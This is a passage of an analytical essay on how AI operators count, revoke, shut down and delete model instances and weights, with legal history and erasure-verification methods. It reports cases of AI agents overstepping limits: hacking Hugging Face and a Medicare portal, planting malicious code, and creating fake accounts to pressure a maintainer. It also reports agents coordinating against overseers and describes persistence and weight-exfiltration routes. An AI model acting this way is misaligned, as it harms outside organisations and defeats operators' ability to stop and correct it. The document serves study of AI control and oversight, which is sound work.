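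The case for treating a model's instances as a single entity is that they start out identical and may have the same goals. If they all work toward one goal, ending one conversation is no loss, since other instances can carry on. Arbel and colleagues see some evidence for this in shutdown tests, where models that already resisted being switched off resisted more after reading that no other copy existed. This suggests that some models care about their copies, although a test with a few prompts can't show how stable that is.

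If each instance is its own agent, an instance that steals passwords is like a single corrupt guardsman. The operator can stop it and wipe its notes while the other instances keep working. Deleting the weights would also end thousands of agents that had done nothing wrong. If all the copies are one agent, stopping that instance achieves very little, because the others will continue what it was doing. The operator then has to reach every copy, including any that outsiders hold.

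The right way to count also depends on what makes the system dangerous. If the danger is an ability, such as knowing how to make a biological weapon, any surviving copy of the weights has it, no matter how many agents there are or what their goals are. If the danger is a project that some agents are pursuing, you can't reliably tell from the weights which agents belong to it. The group that attacked Hugging Face included instances of two models, while most instances in the same tests never found the board. Deleting the internal model on July 11 would have left the GPT-5.6 Sol agents running, with all the group's notes.

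Real cases will be messier than the twins. An agent can change gradually until none of its original parts are left, and two instances can behave alike while pursuing different goals. To avoid counting agents directly, Arbel and colleagues propose an "algorithmic corporation", a legal entity that humans own and AIs run. It holds money and compute, and can act only with a digital certificate. The AIs running it would have a strong reason to share the certificate only with AIs that have the same goals, since others might waste the money. Over time, each corporation should come to behave like one agent, which a court could punish by taking its assets, above all its compute. The proposal does less about an agent that runs on stolen computing time and never joins a corporation.

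### Whether copies act like a corps

The July agents built a rough chain of command in about a day. One of them had concluded that its exercise was impossible and posted a request for ideas. Three hours later, according to Wijk and colleagues, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. After about ten hours, a new agent arrived with the same exercise and a much larger computing budget. The first agent sent it a file of findings and let it take over. The successor gave out hundreds of assignments, and the recipients often passed parts of the work on to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that originated with the successor.

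Agents also took risks for the group. Some experiments could leave an agent unable to finish its own exercise, so recruiters looked for volunteers with little budget left. One volunteer was told to proceed only if it accepted "permadeath", and it decided to go ahead.

Discipline among the agents was uneven. They had code words for pausing or vetoing an action, but one agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan and then went ahead. Another reacted furiously when it found that someone had overwritten its work. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 agents began signing messages cryptographically. One agent judged the attack on Hugging Face malicious and stayed out of it, but of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent soon joined. Agents often noted in their reasoning that their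 actions were out of bounds.

These details are much less well established than the group's size and the attack itself. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on AI agents to read most of them, and the agents made mistakes and may have exaggerated how well organized the group was.

The biggest difference from a human corps is that these agents had no shared past. The Colombian studies found that fighters went back to crime through men they had served with for years, so keeping old comrades apart might have helped. The July agents were strangers, yet they understood very terse messages at once. Wijk and colleagues think this may be because they were instances of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. One researcher pointed out that OpenAI had also trained agents to collaborate in certain situations. If such a group were dispersed, a fresh set of instances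 could form the same bonds by the next day, as they did after OpenAI erased the earlier board.

The group also moved faster than the people who might have stopped it. The attack peaked between July 11 and 13. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, and OpenAI wrote the next day as a worried customer. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until July 20.

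Copies don't always support each other, though. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment with three instances of the same Claude model. Researchers told each instance to rewrite a program on a shared machine, but assigned each one a different programming language. The instances started with no information about each other. The researchers let them work for four hours and repeated the test 120 times for each model.

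In every model tested, the instances soon concluded that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and they fought back. They disabled each other's accounts, shut down each other's programs and planted malicious code. Some of this code copied itself, and they disguised some of it as another agent's work. The endings varied a lot by model. Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 percent of its runs, sometimes after one instance had locked the others out and then let them back in. Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or did not settle. In many of the truces, the instances left written apologies, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to decide.

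So identical weights don't by themselves make instances allies. These instances fought because of their instructions, and in July the agents cooperated because they shared a problem. In other Anthropic tests, copies in the same situation tended to make the same choices, even without any loyalty to each other. When 30 agents started building a game at the same moment, 18 gave their line of work the same name. When three to eight agents played competing sellers with a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. They matched prices to the penny even after the researchers removed every direct means of communication. Anthropic expects more variety in real use, where agents will have different histories and often run on different models.

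A ruler who fears his guard can play its factions against each other or hope for an informer. An operator could also try to set instances against one another, but the rivalry would last only as long as the conflicting instructions, and the better models in Anthropic's test usually resolved it by talking to each other. The similarity between copies probably matters more for disbanding a system. Anderson warns in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that misbehavior arising from an agent's situation may be correlated across instances, and that agents that are safe individually can still form an unsafe group. An operator that finds one instance behaving dangerously should therefore suspect every instance in a similar position, even if each has its own goals and counts as a separate agent.

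### What the law has meant by shutdown

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill about the largest AI models that would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". A full shutdown meant that the developer would stop training the model and stop operating every covered model and derivative under its control. Derivatives included unmodified copies, along with copies that someone had fine-tuned moderately or combined with other software. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, and AGORA, a public collection of AI laws, lists it as defunct in its entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*.

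The bill would have required developers to shut down only the copies they controlled. Requiring more would have been odd, because a developer can't switch off a copy that a stranger has downloaded, but this limit left out the copies that are hardest to deal with. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model with less than $10 million worth of compute would not have counted as a developer and would have had no obligations under the bill. A student model distilled from a covered model is not a copy, so it would have fallen outside the definition of a derivative. Even for the developer's own copies, a full shutdown meant only that they stopped running. A developer could have met that definition while keeping the weights on disk and restarted the model the next morning.

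The bill also reached beyond the developer to operators of computing clusters. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, they would have needed the ability to shut down any resources a customer was using to train an advanced model. The final text also covered resources the customer was using to operate models. This approach works through the chips, so it doesn't depend on who owns the weights. But it applied only to customers who used enough compute to train a covered model, and running a finished copy usually takes far less.

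California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, is mainly about transparency and has no full-shutdown requirement. It requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades the control of its developer or user. Arbel and colleagues point out that the law does not specify how to attribute such an evasion when one model runs as millions of instances or starts its own agents. Under SB 53, the Hugging Face attack could count as one evasion by a group, two by two models or about 700 by individual agents.

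## Stopping instances and revoking access

Revoking access is the closest an AI operator can come to collecting soldiers' rifles. The operator withdraws the credentials, accounts, network connections and chips through which a system acts, but the weights stay where they are. The model can't produce any text without chips, and it can do little with that text if it lacks credentials and connections.

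An officer disarms a soldier by taking the rifle. A password or access key is a string of characters, so an agent that hands one over may still have a copy in its notes. The operator instead cancels it at the service that accepts it, which doesn't require the agent's consent. UN disarmament is voluntary, and a ruler who can't get soldiers to consent needs a trick, like the one Severus used on the Praetorian Guard, or cannons, like those Mahmud II used on the Janissaries.

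### What an operator switches off

Suppose a company runs an agent that handles its invoices. The agent reads the company's mail, logs in to the accounting system and can rent extra servers when it has a lot to do. The company then finds that the agent has been paying invoices from suppliers that don't exist, and decides to stop it.

The first step is to end the running programs, which takes seconds. An instance in the middle of a task stops there, possibly with only half of the day's payments made. Data centers usually have software that restarts any program that crashes, so the operator also has to change that software's settings, or a new instance may be running a minute later. Everything on disk stays there, including the weights, the agent's notes and any passwords in those notes.

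An operator can end programs only on its own machines. For many agents, the harness runs on a customer's computer and sends requests to a model in someone else's data center. The company that hosts the model can't end the harness, but it can refuse its requests.

The next step is to cancel the agent's keys and tokens. A token here is a temporary pass that a service issues after a login. Many services look up a key every time someone uses it, so a cancelled key fails at the next attempt. Others accept a token until it expires without checking whether it has been cancelled, so it can keep working for another hour or so. If the agent used its accounting login to create a second user, cancelling the first login usually leaves the second one working, and the company has to search the logs to find it.

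Closing network routes is cruder and therefore more reliable. A firewall rule that blocks all traffic in and out of the agent's machines takes effect within seconds or minutes. The agent then can't use passwords for outside services from those machines, even passwords the company doesn't know about. But instances on the same internal network may still reach each other. OpenAI's agents left their messages in an internal store of software packages, and a firewall facing the internet would not have stopped that. Closing the agent's account with a cloud company normally stops the servers it rented there, but somebody has to know the account exists.

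Finally, the operator can release the compute, freeing the chips for other jobs. No instance can then start until somebody assigns it chips again, which could happen the same afternoon because the weights are still on disk.

People are too slow to stop some harmful actions, because an agent can do a lot of damage in the minutes before anyone looks at a screen. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic safeguard that uses a classifier, a smaller AI system that sorts actions into harmless and suspicious. The classifier checks for models that try to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly get internet access. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human, but it can't stop actions it fails to recognize as suspicious.

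### What the switch does not reach

All these steps act on machines and accounts that the operator controls or at least knows about. Suppose the invoice agent has also opened an account with a small hosting company, copied its notes there and set up a *scheduled job*, an instruction to run a program at fixed times. Every night at two, the program sends the notes to a language model with a request to carry on.

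If an agent has scheduled a job on a hosting company's server, the job will still run after the operator stops every instance in its own data center. If the program calls the operator's model, it will get an error, but if it calls another model, the agent can continue. The hosting company could delete the job, but has no reason to until someone reports it. A militia can similarly hide rifles in a barn before disarmament officers arrive, but someone has to go back for them, whereas the job starts automatically.

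In 2026, AI models left things on other people's systems on a small scale. Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking skills, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The upload happened during a security test that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet.

In another test, by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 went beyond its task and affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. Ending an instance does not remove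 a package or account that it has put on another site. To remove one, the operator needs the site's help or the password that the agent used.

### The order to cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A much larger revocation, unrelated to any misbehaving agent, took place in June 2026. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, with strict safeguards against its use for hacking. The same day, it released Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of vetted partners who defend computer systems. Both have the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The US government then learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite the safeguards. In one case, the model had also written code that exploited a vulnerability.

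At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an order from the Commerce Department. The order required a license for any export or transfer of the two models, including to any foreign person anywhere in the world, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). This included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

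It did so the same evening. Customers learned that their running Fable 5 sessions would end with an error and that programs' requests to the model would also return an error, according to 9to5Mac's *Anthropic pulls Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5*. New sessions in Anthropic's own products would use the customer's default model or the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people.

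Customers still had their harnesses, prompts and memory files. Anthropic advised them to move their programs to its other models, which the order didn't affect. An agent built on Fable 5 could therefore continue on Opus 4.8, though probably with somewhat less skill. Anthropic also kept the weights. The order restricted who could use or receive the models but did not require the company to destroy anything.

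The government relaxed the order in two stages. On June 26 it exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reports that about 100 organizations could regain access under this exemption, and that the order had affected the National Security Agency. Fable 5 stayed off, so for a few days selected organizations could use the version with fewer safeguards while the public had neither. Revocation can be this selective because an operator grants access to each customer separately and can cancel it the next day, whereas a ruler who returns rifles to a few trusted units can't be as sure of recovering them.

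On June 30 the Commerce Department lifted the controls altogether, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Customers regained access to Fable 5 on July 1. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that the interruption lasted 18 days. During that time, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique described in the Amazon report in over 99 percent of cases.

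It is doubtful whether the order prevented any attacks. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit one of them. The company stood to benefit from that result, but it named the models, so others could check it.

The government's power to order a revocation like this is also unsettled. Mayer Brown cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the Commerce Department did not treat remote use of software as an export if nobody transferred the software itself. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says the department regularly sends private letters like this to chip exporters, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. A developer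 doesn't need any of these powers to stop its own model.

The order also did not cover other companies' models. On June 13, one day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* describes as the top open model at the time. The timing was presumably a coincidence, since training a large model takes much longer than a day. Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*, explains that on June 13 only subscribers to Z.ai's coding service could use the model. Z.ai published the weights on June 16 as a 1.51-terabyte download.

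For those three days Z.ai could have withdrawn GLM-5.2, as Anthropic had withdrawn Fable 5. Afterwards it could close its own service, but anyone who had downloaded the file could keep using it.

GLM-5.2 was not a full substitute for Fable 5. On a test of writing business documents, it scored 1,266 points, compared with 1,356 for Opus 4.8 and 1,587 for Fable 5. But the government was worried about hacking, and two security companies found GLM-5.2 on par with leading American models in that area, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*. The article points out that OpenAI will probably detect and ban an attacker who uses ChatGPT, but nobody can ban one who runs GLM-5.2 on their own machines.

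### How long it takes to notice

In June the government told Anthropic which models to switch off. But when an agent misbehaves, the operator first has to notice it, which took months in several cases in 2026.

In the early hours of June 19, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

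OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, 54 days later, after a review of billions of old runs. It waited until September 10 to email Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. The email went to an inbox for public tips, and the agency's security staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard of the breach nine days after the email. Officials were furious about the delay, according to *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026). In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologized for both the unauthorized access and its handling of the response.

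The agent had also created a small test file on the government's server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records or kept a way back in. If it had kept one, OpenAI could not have closed it by stopping agents on its own machines. Services Australia would have had to do that, and for twelve weeks it didn't know there was anything to look for. When an agent leaves something on someone else's system, how quickly the company tells the owner matters as much as how quickly it notices.

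The Philadelphia case was more trivial and took about as long. On July 18, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a police site about unsolved murders, the model filled in a form indicating that it might have information about one of them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police later found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. Anthropic notified them on October 7, 81 days after the model sent the tip, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). Two days later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) listed the submission of sensitive forms as one of four kinds of unintended behavior and described the real-world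 impact of all the known cases as minimal.

Anthropic took even longer to find an incident from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorized access to an outside system during a security test. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a first search of about 141,000 transcripts missed it. The company found it in August while assembling transcripts for the evaluator METR, and then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude reviewed, and the search found no other cases as severe.

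The runs had presumably ended long before the companies found these cases, so there was no instance left to stop. Both companies had detailed records all along, much more than Mahmud had. But nobody can read hundreds of millions of transcripts by hand, and OpenAI took about a week after the peak of the Hugging Face attack to trace it to its own agents.

Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in an ordinary web form, yet the police did not hear about it for 81 days. Companies will probably respond faster in future, since they now scan far more transcripts and have begun to use automatic stops. A model that deliberately hides its actions could slow them down again.

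### Why custody makes AI easier to disarm than soldiers

An operator that controls every copy of a model can disarm it much more easily than any ruler can disarm a guard. UN officials have to disarm fighters one at a time, whereas Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from all its customers in an evening.

Revocation is also more complete than disarmament. An operator with full custody knows which servers hold the weights, while UN officers can only estimate how many rifles a group has. The operator also keeps a stopped instance's skills, which are in the weights, and its memories, which are in its files, whereas discharged soldiers take their training and their ties to old comrades with them. The operator doesn't have to kill or exile anyone, or spend years looking for plots by former soldiers.

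The ability to undo a revocation may be an even bigger advantage. A ruler who disarms his guard on a false suspicion loses good soldiers and makes enemies of trained fighters, so he has reason to wait until he is sure, which may be too late. Anthropic believed that the June order rested on a misunderstanding. Even if it did, most customers lost the models for 18 days, which was bad for the defenders who relied on Mythos 5 but did no permanent damage to the model. An operator can therefore stop a model on fairly weak evidence, investigate while it is off, and restart it if the suspicion was wrong.

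Companies may still hesitate to shut down a model. *Can we just pull the plug?*, part of If Anyone Builds It's online material for a book on the dangers of superhuman AI, argues that it is hard to get companies to shut off a source of revenue. It also accuses them of explaining away earlier warning signs, such as models that planned to steal their own weights. Anthropic switched off its two newest models within hours, but under a legal order that it objected to. That is good evidence that a company can stop a popular model quickly, but it gives little reason to think a company would do so on its own suspicion.

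This advantage depends on the developer, or a company it has authorized, controlling every machine that stores or runs the weights. Fable 5 was also available through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so Anthropic already relied on three other companies for that control. The operator also has to act before a copy gets out. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that a smarter-than-human AI would conceal its plans until it could escape, so its operator might notice only when it already had code running elsewhere. The Medicare and Philadelphia cases make it plausible that the operator would need weeks to notice, though they are not evidence that a model could copy its weights out, since neither company reported that. By the time it noticed, the developer would be in the same position as Z.ai after June 16, able to close its own service while other people went on running the model.

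## Deleting weights and proving that no copy remains

Revocation leaves the weights on disk, so the operator, or anyone who later gains control of its servers, can start the model again. Deleting the weights would prevent that. Developers have reasons to keep old weights, but one that decides a model is too dangerous to keep must erase the copies it knows about, find the ones it has forgotten, and convince others that none is left. Engineers know how to erase weights. Finding every copy is difficult, as any huge inventory is, and convincing a suspicious outsider may be impossible with present methods.

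### Erasing a copy on a known drive

When a computer deletes a file in the ordinary way, it removes the file from its index and marks the space as free. The contents stay on the drive until something else overwrites them, and until then recovery software can often restore the file.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the standard American guidance on securely erasing stored data, and issued the current revision in September 2025. The July draft of that revision, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), describes the methods.

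The simplest way to delete weights is to overwrite all the storage a user can reach. Some organizations used to do this as many as 39 times with different patterns, but Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against it because the repetition adds very little protection. Overwriting also misses parts of modern drives. A solid-state drive with 1,024 gigabytes of memory may let the user reach only 900, and it moves data internally to spread the wear. Old data can therefore remain in the 124 gigabytes that ordinary commands don't reach, enough to hold almost a fifth of DeepSeek-R1.

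Many drives have built-in erase commands that also cover these hidden areas. Even a well-equipped laboratory should be unable to recover the data afterward if the manufacturer implemented the commands correctly, but the user has to trust that it did. The alternative is to burn the drive, melt it or dissolve it in acid. Chandramouli and Hibbard recommend shredding and pulverizing only for the least sensitive data, because modern drives store data so densely. Shooting a hole through a drive can leave parts of it readable.

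*Cryptographic erasure* is much faster. If a developer encrypts the weights before storing them, it can later destroy the key and leave the encrypted file where it is. This typically takes a fraction of a second, however large the file. It may also be the only practical method for weights in cloud storage, because the customer can't access the physical drives.

Cryptographic erasure works only if the developer encrypted the data before writing it to the drive and destroys every copy of the key, including any in a backup or with a third party. The encryption must also stay secure, because anyone who breaks it or finds a forgotten key can recover the whole model. The final version of NIST's revised *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* leaves most other techniques to outside standards but expands the advice on cryptographic erasure, including when an organization may rely on keys that someone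 else manages, according to the notice announcing it.

OpenAI told investigators that it had encrypted the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Destroying the key now might not be enough to erase the model. Chandramouli and Hibbard warn against relying on cryptographic erasure if a drive held the sensitive data in readable form before it was encrypted. If OpenAI stored the weights unencrypted while the model was in use, traces of them could still be on those drives.

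### Finding the other copies

All of these methods require somebody to identify the drive first. For a large AI model, finding every drive that holds a copy is most of the work. Chandramouli and Hibbard assume that an organization already knows where its sensitive information is, and leave finding it outside the scope of their guidance. They add that an organization that skips this step will probably lose control of some of its drives.

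Copies accumulate during training. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, an analysis of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, estimates that a training cluster has 10,000 to 100,000 chips. The cluster holds many copies of the weights at once, usually split across chips because a large model doesn't fit on one. The developer also saves checkpoints. Saving one every four hours during a 90-day training run would produce 540 checkpoints, or 1,620 copies if the storage system keeps three of each file in case a drive fails. Developers usually delete most of the older checkpoints to save space, but often with ordinary deletion, which leaves the contents on the drive.

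More copies appear after training. Researchers copy the weights for experiments, and engineers convert them to more compact formats. The finished model then goes to serving machines in several data centers, some of which may belong to other companies. Each machine may keep one copy on disk, so it can restart quickly, and another in its chips' memory. Backup software may copy any of these disks overnight.

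Some copies are made by accident. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes*, an account of attempts to erase everything on an AI server, explains that an operating system moves data from memory to disk when memory runs short, so a piece of a model can end up on a disk. Network switches also have their own memory. Such remnants are usually fragments, and most memory chips lose their contents when the power goes off, so a complete checkpoint on a forgotten backup drive is a much greater worry.

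Better records would help auditors tell which versions of a model had been on which chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that AI chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory, or just a *hash* of them. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and practically any change to the data produces a different one. This could be feasible in one to five years, according to the paper's estimate.

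Chandramouli and Hibbard recommend a certificate for each erased drive that records its serial number, the erasure method, the tool and the name of the person responsible. The certificates show that somebody erased the listed drives, but they can't show that the list was complete. UN officers give a fighter a similar receipt for his rifle, which can't show that he has no others.

### The odds with 200 storage places

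Suppose a developer has found 200 places that hold a complete copy of the weights, and each attempt to clear one succeeds with probability 0.99. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all of them succeed is

0.99^200 ≈ 0.134,

or about 13 percent. On average, two places still have a copy afterwards, and one is enough to restart the model. To have a 95 percent chance of clearing all 200, the developer would need to fail at only about one place in 3,900.

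Real failures often have a common cause. All the machines in one data center may use the same faulty erasure script, or a whole class of backups may be missing from the instructions. This changes the result a great deal even if each place, taken alone, still has a 99 percent chance of being clear:

| How failures are related | Chance that all 200 places are clear | After repeating the erasure in the same way |
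|---|---|---|
| Each place fails independently | 13% | 98% |
| There are 20 data centers with 10 places each, and a mistake at one affects all 10 | 82% | 82% |
| One flaw in the software affects all 200 | 99% | 99% |

When failures share a cause, complete success is more likely, because the failures cluster instead of being scattered. But when something does go wrong, it goes wrong in ten places or in all 200. Repeating the work also stops helping, because a flawed script misses the same drives both times. If failures were independent, a second attempt would catch nearly everything the first one missed. A developer should therefore have a different team do the second round with different tools, preferably working from an inventory that the team drew up itself.

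These figures also depend on the list of 200 being complete. If there is a one-in-five chance that a copy exists somewhere else, the overall chance of success can't exceed 80 percent, however carefully the developer clears the listed locations. And if an employee has deliberately hidden a copy, the failure rate of the erasure tools can't be used to estimate the chance of finding it.

### Orders to destroy models

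A government can order a company to delete a model, and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has done so several times. Its 2021 settlement with Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, required the company to delete face recognition models developed with users' photos. In 2022, WW, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to pay $1.5 million because its weight-loss app for children had collected their data without parental permission. The company also had to destroy the data and any algorithms derived from it.

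The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used a face recognition system that wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters. Under its 2023 settlement with the FTC, it had to delete the images and any models built from them, and tell outside companies that had received the images to delete them too. The FTC made similar demands of Ring, which sells doorbell cameras, in 2023 and of the antivirus company Avast in 2024.

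The FTC relied mostly on Everalbum's own word that it had complied. The company had to confirm the deletion in a written statement under penalty of perjury. FTC orders also usually let the agency demand records and interview employees, but they did not require a technical demonstration that no copy remained.

A sworn statement was probably good enough in these cases. A pharmacy chain has little to gain from secretly keeping a face recognition model that it can't openly use, and it risks being reported by a disgruntled employee and prosecuted if it does. A sworn statement is much weaker evidence when the model is worth billions of dollars or gives its owner a military advantage.

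European regulators have a related problem. According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), the European Data Protection Board considers that regulators may order a company to retrain a model if it processed the data illegally. Researchers are developing cryptographic proofs that a company has removed someone's data from a model, without revealing the weights. But no mechanism shows that the company then put the corrected model into service, so it could prove that it had made the correction while its customers kept using the old model.

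### The demand that OpenAI account for its weights

After the July attack on Hugging Face, the essay *…but have the weights left the server?* argued that OpenAI should have to show that the AI did not copy itself to someone else's computer. It calls for the same every time an AI breaks out of its test environment, with as much evidence as the company can provide to convince independent experts.

The essay concedes that an escaped copy does not seem very likely in this case, but it objects that people treated the incident as over without asking whether a copy had escaped. Companies in other dangerous industries have to show that their products are safe, but here outsiders assumed that the weights had stayed put because nobody had reported otherwise.

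The question seems reasonable, and OpenAI could partly answer it. An agent's tools normally run on a different machine from the one that holds the weights, so investigators could start with the records of which accounts and programs read the weight files. They could also check how much data left the machines that store the weights. A file of several hundred gigabytes is large compared with the text a model normally sends out, although a slow transfer would be harder to spot. At one megabyte per second, a file the size of DeepSeek-R1 would take almost eight days to transfer.

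Good logs could satisfy independent experts who believe the logs are genuine, but not anyone who suspects the company of editing them or keeping a secret copy of the weights.

### Why a rival would not believe it

Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers the harder case of a country that has trained a catastrophically dangerous model and assures a rival that it has deleted the model. His definition includes models that couldn't cause a disaster directly but could help build a dangerous successor. He argues that verifying the deletion could be infeasible, even if the country had deleted every copy.

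He argues from the premise that weights are easy to copy and that ordinary training makes many copies. An inspector would need to know where every copy went.

Even if the country kept tamper-proof logs from the first day of training, Barnett argues, somebody could still extract the weights through a *side channel*, by working out what a chip is processing from physical traces such as its power use. The developer could take the weights out of its own secure hardware far more easily than an outside thief could, because it owns the building and employs the engineers. And if monitoring begins only after the rival becomes alarmed, someone may already have moved a copy elsewhere.

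Barnett concludes that no one yet knows how to verify that weights have been deleted. Once the weights exist, he thinks, outsiders would have to monitor at least how the developer uses its chips and whether the weights leave its systems. This monitoring might still come too late, and it would be much harder than monitoring training, because a model that needs tens of thousands of chips to train can run on a few.

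Barnett mentions the START treaties, in which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. Inspectors who watch a crew cut up a missile know that there is one fewer missile, but watching a crew melt a hard drive doesn't show whether copies of the weights remain elsewhere.

The argument doesn't show that verification is impossible in principle. Barnett describes several ways a copy could escape notice, and researchers are working on most of them. The argument also assumes a determined state with excellent engineers and a strong motive to cheat. A regulator dealing with an ordinary company could reasonably accept weaker proof. But a dangerous model is the kind somebody might want to keep, so the people who most need proof of its deletion probably can't get it.

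### Filling a machine with random numbers

A single machine can give convincing proof that it has erased its memory. In *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (2010), Perito and Tsudik worked out how a small device, such as a sensor in a water system, can do this even if malicious software controls it.

An inspector can check that a device's memory has been erased by filling it with random bits. If the memory holds *n* bits, the inspector's computer sends the device *n* random bits, which the device must store and then send back. Random bits can't be compressed, so they take up the entire memory. If the device keeps 100 bits of its old contents, it has no room for 100 of the random bits and has to guess them. It will guess them all correctly about once in 2^100 attempts, which in practice means never. After the device returns the correct bits, the inspector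 can install new software knowing that none of the old contents remain.

The proof works only if the inspector knows the true size of the memory and nobody has added hardware to the device. A small program that the attacker can't change must do the reading and writing. The device must also have no contact with anyone else during the test. Otherwise it could send the random bits to an accomplice, keep its old contents, and retrieve the bits when it needs them.

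AI servers have far more memory than a sensor. Amodo Design calculates that sending about 500 terabytes of random data to fill a full rack of servers would take two to three hours over a fast connection. It therefore proposes having the server generate the data itself from a short random seed. The server's operator could then cheat by keeping the weights and recomputing a piece of the data only when the inspector asks for it.

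To prevent this, the method makes each value depend on a long chain of other values, so that recomputing a missing one takes many steps. The inspector asks for values at random places and allows very little time for the answer. The test is secure if the number of steps a cheating server can complete before the deadline (*q*) is less than the smallest number it needs to reconstruct a missing value (γ). In Amodo Design's experiments, a processor could do 40.9 million steps per second, so with a deadline of one millisecond, *q* was 40,900. The designers set γ at 65,536.

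The extra computation makes this slow. With one large chain structure, filling 130 gibibytes of memory would have taken about 61 hours. With the memory split into chunks and processed in parallel, Amodo Design estimated 43 minutes for one compute tray of Nvidia's GB200, a recent AI system, excluding the disks. Filling 15 terabytes of disk could take more than 24 hours, because the drive Amodo Design tested slowed drastically after the first 12 gibibytes. These figures are projections from smaller tests. The complete procedure has so far run on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobby computer.

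The inspector also has to wipe everything at the same time. Otherwise, the operator can move the weights to a disk or neighboring server that is not being tested. Amodo Design expects somewhat less than one gibibyte per system to remain unwiped, mainly because the operating system needs it. A 671-gigabyte model would not fit in that space on one server, but the operator could perhaps hide small pieces of it across a thousand servers.

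Even a perfect wipe proves only that the wiped machines no longer hold the weights. The operator could have copied the weights to a drive in another city an hour before the inspector arrived.

### Recording everything that leaves

To rule out that earlier copy, the inspector needs evidence about what left the building before the wipe. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes putting network taps on every wire between an AI cluster and the outside world. The taps compute hashes of everything that enters or leaves. An auditor receives only the hashes, which don't reveal the company's secrets, but can later pick any hash and demand the original data. If the company produces altered data, the hash won't match. A separate gateway device is meant to remove messages hidden in the physical signal, which the hashes would not capture.

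Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* makes this part of a larger plan for two rival states. After the auditor picks a sample, the operator loads the original data onto isolated computers inside the facility. These rerun the computation that supposedly produced the data and check that the result is the same. If someone had disguised a piece of the weights as a chatbot's answer to a customer, the rerun would produce a different answer.

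Random checks work well against a large theft. Suppose someone smuggles out DeepSeek-R1 in 671,000 pieces of one megabyte each, and the auditor checks one piece of traffic in every 100,000. The auditor would expect to check about seven of the stolen pieces, with about a 0.1 percent chance of missing them all. Cankaya argues more generally that an attacker who needs to remain undetected fails the first time a check catches him.

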